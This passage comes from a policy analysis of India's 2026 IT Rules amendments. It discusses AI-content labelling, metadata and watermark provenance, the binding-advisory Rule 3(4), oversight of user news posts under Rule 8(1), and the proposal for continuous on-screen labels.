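Krishnan's remarks at the Nasscom event suggest that the government expects companies such as OpenAI and Google to write the record when their tools generate content. WITNESS doubts that the rules achieve this. It argues that because the rules regulate intermediaries, the burden will in practice fall on the platforms that host content, while developers have no matching duty to mark it at the source. SFLC.in raised the same doubt about the draft. MeitY then added metadata to the duties in Rule 3(3), but this did not resolve the problem.

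In a letter of 27 March, BSA (2026) asked MeitY to review the rules within three to five months. It also proposed dividing responsibility differently, so that the company that builds an AI application would have to mark the content and the developer of the underlying model would not. BSA argues that model developers lack the technical ability to mark what other companies' applications produce. This argument is persuasive when the application company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, but less so when the developer runs the model on its own servers and sends back a finished picture, because the developer could add the mark before sending it. BSA's members include OpenAI and other model developers, which have an interest in how this responsibility is divided.

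Metadata is easy to lose, even when it is properly written and a rule calls it "permanent". A platform that resizes or compresses an upload creates a new file, and the metadata disappears unless the software copies it across. A screenshot copies what is on the screen but not the original file's metadata. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* acknowledges that people can strip or fake metadata, but considers an open standard that works across platforms a better basis for enforcement than detectors alone. Neither BSA nor WITNESS gives a figure for how often metadata survives uploading and sharing, so the size of the problem in India is uncertain.

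BSA proposes combining several methods. Besides attaching metadata, a service can hide a watermark in the picture, which may survive after the metadata has gone. It can also calculate a digital fingerprint from the content and store it in a database. A platform that receives a picture without metadata can then look for the watermark or compare the picture's fingerprint with those in the database, and may be able to recover the original record. The final rules accept other "provenance mechanisms", so they allow this combination but do not require it.

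BSA also recommends that governments prohibit companies from stripping provenance data except for security reasons. India's rules already forbid services from enabling the removal of a label or metadata, and MeitY gives an "export without metadata" button as an example of what they may not offer. It is less clear whether a platform breaks this rule when its ordinary compression software discards metadata. If so, large platforms may have to rebuild the systems that process every upload; otherwise, compression, the most common way metadata is lost, remains lawful.

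WITNESS's main technical criticism is that the rules require neither a way to verify the records that survive, such as cryptographic signatures, nor a common format. A platform may therefore be unable to tell a genuine record from a forgery, and one company's software may not recognise another's identifier. A European Commission (2026) study assesses marking techniques against the EU AI Act, which requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. India's rules also have a feasibility qualifier, but they do not name the qualities a technique should have. They also leave "technically feasible" undefined, so a company could argue that an expensive method is not feasible for it.

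The identifier has to identify the service's computer resource, whereas a C2PA record can list each tool and edit. WITNESS gives the example of a human rights group that uses AI to subtitle its footage, which then permanently carries a platform's identifier. That example is weak because MeitY lists subtitles among the uses that are not SGI. A stronger example would be a news organisation that publishes an AI reconstruction of a police shooting, since the identifier would show which service produced the video but not which parts came from real footage. WITNESS also warns that the government could compel a company to match identifiers to user accounts, and that the rules do not require limits on the personal data in identifiers.

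BSA objected that people can easily remove visible watermarks. The same is true of metadata, but the two fail in different circumstances. Cropping a picture can remove the visible label but leave the metadata, while taking a screenshot removes the metadata but keeps the label. This is a practical reason to require both, as MeitY did, provided that platforms preserve the metadata and can read it.

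## The further amendments proposed in March and April 2026

On 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the labelling rules took effect, MeitY proposed further changes to the IT Rules. TaxGuru's *Draft amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* (2026) reproduces the notice and the draft, which MeitY called "clarificatory and procedural". The changes that mattered most to the industry were a new Rule 3(4), on the ministry's advisories, and a revised Rule 8(1), on news that ordinary users post. On 21 April, MeitY added a proposal on how long labels must stay on screen.

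MeitY promised not to disclose anyone's comments at any stage, so the public record again consists of press reports and whatever organisations chose to publish themselves.

### Rule 3(4) and the ministry's advisories

MeitY has long sent advisories to platforms, including one in 2024 on labelling synthetic output. According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026), no rule tied these advisories to safe harbour, so platforms could contest them or delay acting on them without consequence.

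The proposed rule 3(4) would require an intermediary to follow any clarification, advisory, order, direction, standard operating procedure, code of practice or guideline that MeitY issues on implementing or interpreting its duties. Compliance would become part of due diligence under section 79 of the IT Act. Each document would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and the companies it covers, and be consistent with the Act and the rules.

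MeitY said the change would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. The first reason is partly convincing, because the February rules leave terms such as "prominent" undefined and some companies might welcome authoritative definitions. In a summary of its comments on the draft, DSCI itself asked for guidelines on which breaches could make a company lose its safe harbour.

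Nasscom's representative Ashish Aggarwal told the Economic Times that guidance may help companies apply existing duties but may not create new ones. Nasscom had made a similar argument in 2018 about the rules themselves, saying they could not go further than section 79 allows.

The draft arguably already contains Aggarwal's limit, since an advisory must be consistent with the Act and the rules. But it has no procedure for checking this before an advisory takes effect. A platform that thinks an advisory goes too far could ignore it, but might not learn whether it was right until someone sues it over a user's post and it needs safe harbour as a defence. Most platforms would probably comply, even with an advisory that a court would strike down.

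The Global Network Initiative, a forum on technology and human rights, makes a similar criticism in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026*, arguing that the rule erases the distinction between a lawful order and an administrative preference. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) goes further, saying that platforms would have to obey these documents "instead of" a court order or government notification. That overstates the change, because the draft adds a duty and leaves the existing procedure for court orders and notifications in place.

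DSCI wanted documents to have legal consequences only if they were formally notified and had a basis in statute. It also asked for public consultation, at least 30 days' notice before enforcement and a central public repository. The draft provides for none of these. Unlike a large platform, a start-up may not have lawyers who track every advisory, so it could lose its safe harbour over a document it had never seen. DSCI also worried that MeitY might use advisories to extend the 180 days for which companies must keep certain user data.

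### How an advisory could bring back a fixed label

Rule 3(4) could also reopen the argument over the 10% minimum label size that MeitY dropped in February. This is an inference from the text, and MeitY's notice mentions no such plan. The labelling duty is in Rule 3(3), which advisories under Rule 3(4) could interpret. MeitY could issue a guideline that treats a label as "prominent" only if it covers at least a tenth of the picture, and cite Rule 3(3) as the legal basis.

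Companies would reply that MeitY had considered the 10% figure and removed it, so restoring it would create a new duty. MeitY could answer that "prominent" has to mean something and that a number is one way of interpreting it. A guideline with pictures of acceptable labels would pass Aggarwal's test, but a compulsory percentage for every video probably would not. It is less clear whether a recommended size would pass if companies could depart from it with good reason. In 2025 the public had 22 days to object to the 10% figure, but a guideline under Rule 3(4) could impose it without consultation.

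An October 2026 advisory shows where such disputes might arise. During protests in Delhi, MeitY asked platforms to step up monitoring of false and manipulated content. Business Today's *Govt issues advisory to social media platforms amid CJP protest in capital* (2026) lists recycled visuals, synthetic content and impersonation among the ministry's concerns. Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reports that the advisory also called for labels and context.

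The rules already require a label on a realistic AI video of the protests, but not on an old photograph from another city that someone reposts as new, because the photograph is authentic and unaltered. If Rule 3(4) had been in force and the advisory had asked for a label on the photograph, a platform that didn't add one would have had to argue that MeitY had imposed a duty the rules don't contain.

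Some advisories help users. According to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), MeitY asked platforms on 2 December to share government takedown notices with the people whose posts they affect, along with the action taken and the alleged violation. The request does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power in the IT Act. Rule 3(4) could make such a request binding, though a strict version of Aggarwal's limit might prevent that if no existing rule required platforms to share the notices.

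### Rule 8(1) and users who post news

Part III of the IT Rules contains a code of ethics for digital news publishers and streaming services. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers it, and a committee of officials from several departments hears complaints that publishers and their self-regulatory bodies have not resolved. The new Rule 8(1) would apply Rules 14 to 16 of this part to intermediaries and to news and current affairs content from users who are not publishers. ThePrint's *Govt to notify amendments to IT Rules by May-end* (2026) says this would extend the ministry's oversight, including its blocking and takedown powers. A change to Rule 14 would also let the committee consider matters that the ministry refers to it, even if nobody has complained.

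Under the proposed amendments, a commuter who films a flooded underpass and blames the city council could come before a committee that has mainly dealt with news organisations and streaming services.

Aggarwal objected that the government should not treat intermediaries as publishers of their users' posts. Section 79 rests on the distinction between intermediaries and publishers. The draft does not formally call platforms publishers, and it applies only three of the rules in Part III to them. But those rules include the enforcement powers, so a platform could face directions about users' posts under a system meant for companies with editors.

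Representatives of Meta, Google, YouTube, Snapchat and ShareChat raised the same distinction at a closed meeting with Krishnan in April. They also asked whether they would now lose safe harbour if they failed to follow any written direction. In May, a senior official told ThePrint that the final rules would include some clarification of the difference between publishers and users, but that the ministry's powers would still cover users who share news. The official said the government was concerned with illegal content, whoever published it, and would take care not to harm freedom of speech.

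A false rumour about a riot can do as much damage from a private account as from a news site, but the rules on court orders and government notices already apply to users' unlawful posts. The official did not explain why those rules were inadequate.

The official also said that satire and parody would fall outside the rules, but the draft does not exclude them. DSCI asked MeitY to add an exclusion to Rule 8(1) that also covers educational material and personal opinion, and to apply Part III only to accounts with substantial reach, influence or organised activity. It also wanted MeitY to delay the changes to Rule 14 until the courts had decided whether Part III is constitutional.

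### Labels that stay on screen

The 21 April proposal would amend Rule 3(3)(a)(ii), which now requires a label with "prominent visibility". The new wording, as quoted by ThePrint, would require "continuous and clearly visible display of such label throughout the duration of the content", so a notice that appears only in a video's opening seconds would no longer be enough.

The table applies the three standards to a 20-second AI-generated video.

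| Label | October 2025 draft: 10% of the display | February 2026 rules: "prominent" | April 2026 proposal: continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A band across a tenth of the picture for the first two seconds | Large enough; no duration specified | Open to argument | Not enough |
| A small but readable corner label for all 20 seconds | Too small | Probably enough | Enough |
| A band across a tenth of the picture for all 20 seconds | Enough | Enough | Enough |

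The October draft fixed the label's size. The April proposal would instead set how long the label must appear and let companies choose its size and design, so they would keep much of the flexibility they gained in February.

The proposal is less clear about videos that are only partly synthetic. Suppose a 20-second news report contains a four-second AI reconstruction of a crash. ThePrint reads the proposal as requiring the label for as long as the AI-generated content runs, which would be four seconds. But "the content" could also mean the whole report, in which case viewers would see an AI label over 16 seconds of real footage. MeitY's notice, as quoted in Outlook Money's *Tighter norms MeitY proposes continuous label visibility*, does not settle the question. The notice limits the change to visual display, so a podcast would still need a disclosure only at the start.

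Lepcha (2026), in *Understanding MeitY’s Emerging Framework For AI-Generated Content In India*, expects that companies will have to build the label into the video itself, as a watermark or overlay, instead of relying on captions or descriptions. The wording may not require this, because a notice that stays directly below the picture for the whole clip is arguably continuous too. Lepcha's claim that the new standard is easier to audit is stronger. Anyone can check whether a label lasts 20 seconds, although people may still disagree about whether it is "clearly visible".

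The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, objected in its submission that platforms may lose control of a video once users download, change or repost it, according to CADE's summary, *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*. If a continuous label is part of the picture, it stays on a clip copied from the middle of a video, while a label shown only at the start is lost. Users can still crop out a label in the corner. The foundation's objection is therefore a better argument against holding the first platform liable for altered copies than against continuous labels.

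The foundation also criticised MeitY for changing its proposals during the consultation, which it said could cause "consultation fatigue". Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology extended consultation* records that MeitY had already extended the original deadline from 14 April to 29 April. The second extension, to 7 May, left 16 days for comments on continuous labels.

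Nasscom has no known public position on this proposal. Aggarwal's reported remarks concern Rules 3(4) and 8(1), and DSCI's summary does not discuss continuous labels either. Lepcha warns that global companies may need a separate version of their products for India, which resembles Nasscom's 2025 argument for rules in line with those elsewhere. The similarity makes an objection from Nasscom plausible but does not show that it made one.

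### The position in December 2026

The official who spoke to ThePrint on 22 May expected MeitY to notify the final rules by the end of that month, with the contested clauses and the stricter labels intact. The official said MeitY had already reviewed between 4,000 and 7,000 emails. MeitY did not notify the rules by the end of May.

On 29 July, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, answered a question in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, about whether generative AI services count as intermediaries. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) quotes his written reply that it depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs. The questioner also asked whether the government would issue guidelines separating AI systems that lead users to other people's content from those that generate their own, but Prasada did not promise any.

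This does not resolve the doubt SFLC.in raised about the October draft. A chatbot may be an intermediary when it displays links to other people's pages but not when it generates a picture. If it is not an intermediary, Rule 3(4) would not bind it, and MeitY's advisories would apply to the platforms that host the picture but not to the company whose system made it.

Prasada made another statement on 6 August, which led to some confusion. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) correctly reported the labelling duties and the three-hour removal deadline as existing law. But The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) and Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) presented them as a new draft.

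Those rules had been in force for more than five months. The government's July reply and Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* both confirm the February start. MeitY's March notice lists the February amendment among those already made. The March draft does not change any removal deadline.

On 22 August, an official said MeitY might notify Rule 3(4) separately from the other proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). That would make advisories binding before MeitY settled the disputes over news posts and continuous labels. But no notification of any of the three proposals was known by early December 2026, so they were apparently still pending. The February standard of a "prominent" label still applied.

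Meanwhile, the government had begun discussing a larger change. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported on 4 November that platforms could become liable for content their algorithms promote, and that users could seek faster removal of deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent. SFLC.in (2026), citing the Indian Express, described the talks as a reconsideration of safe harbour. Parliament would have to amend section 79 to narrow the protection, whereas MeitY can change the IT Rules by notification. A narrower section 79 would also make Rule 3(4) less of a threat, because a platform already liable for what its algorithm recommends would have less to lose by ignoring an advisory.
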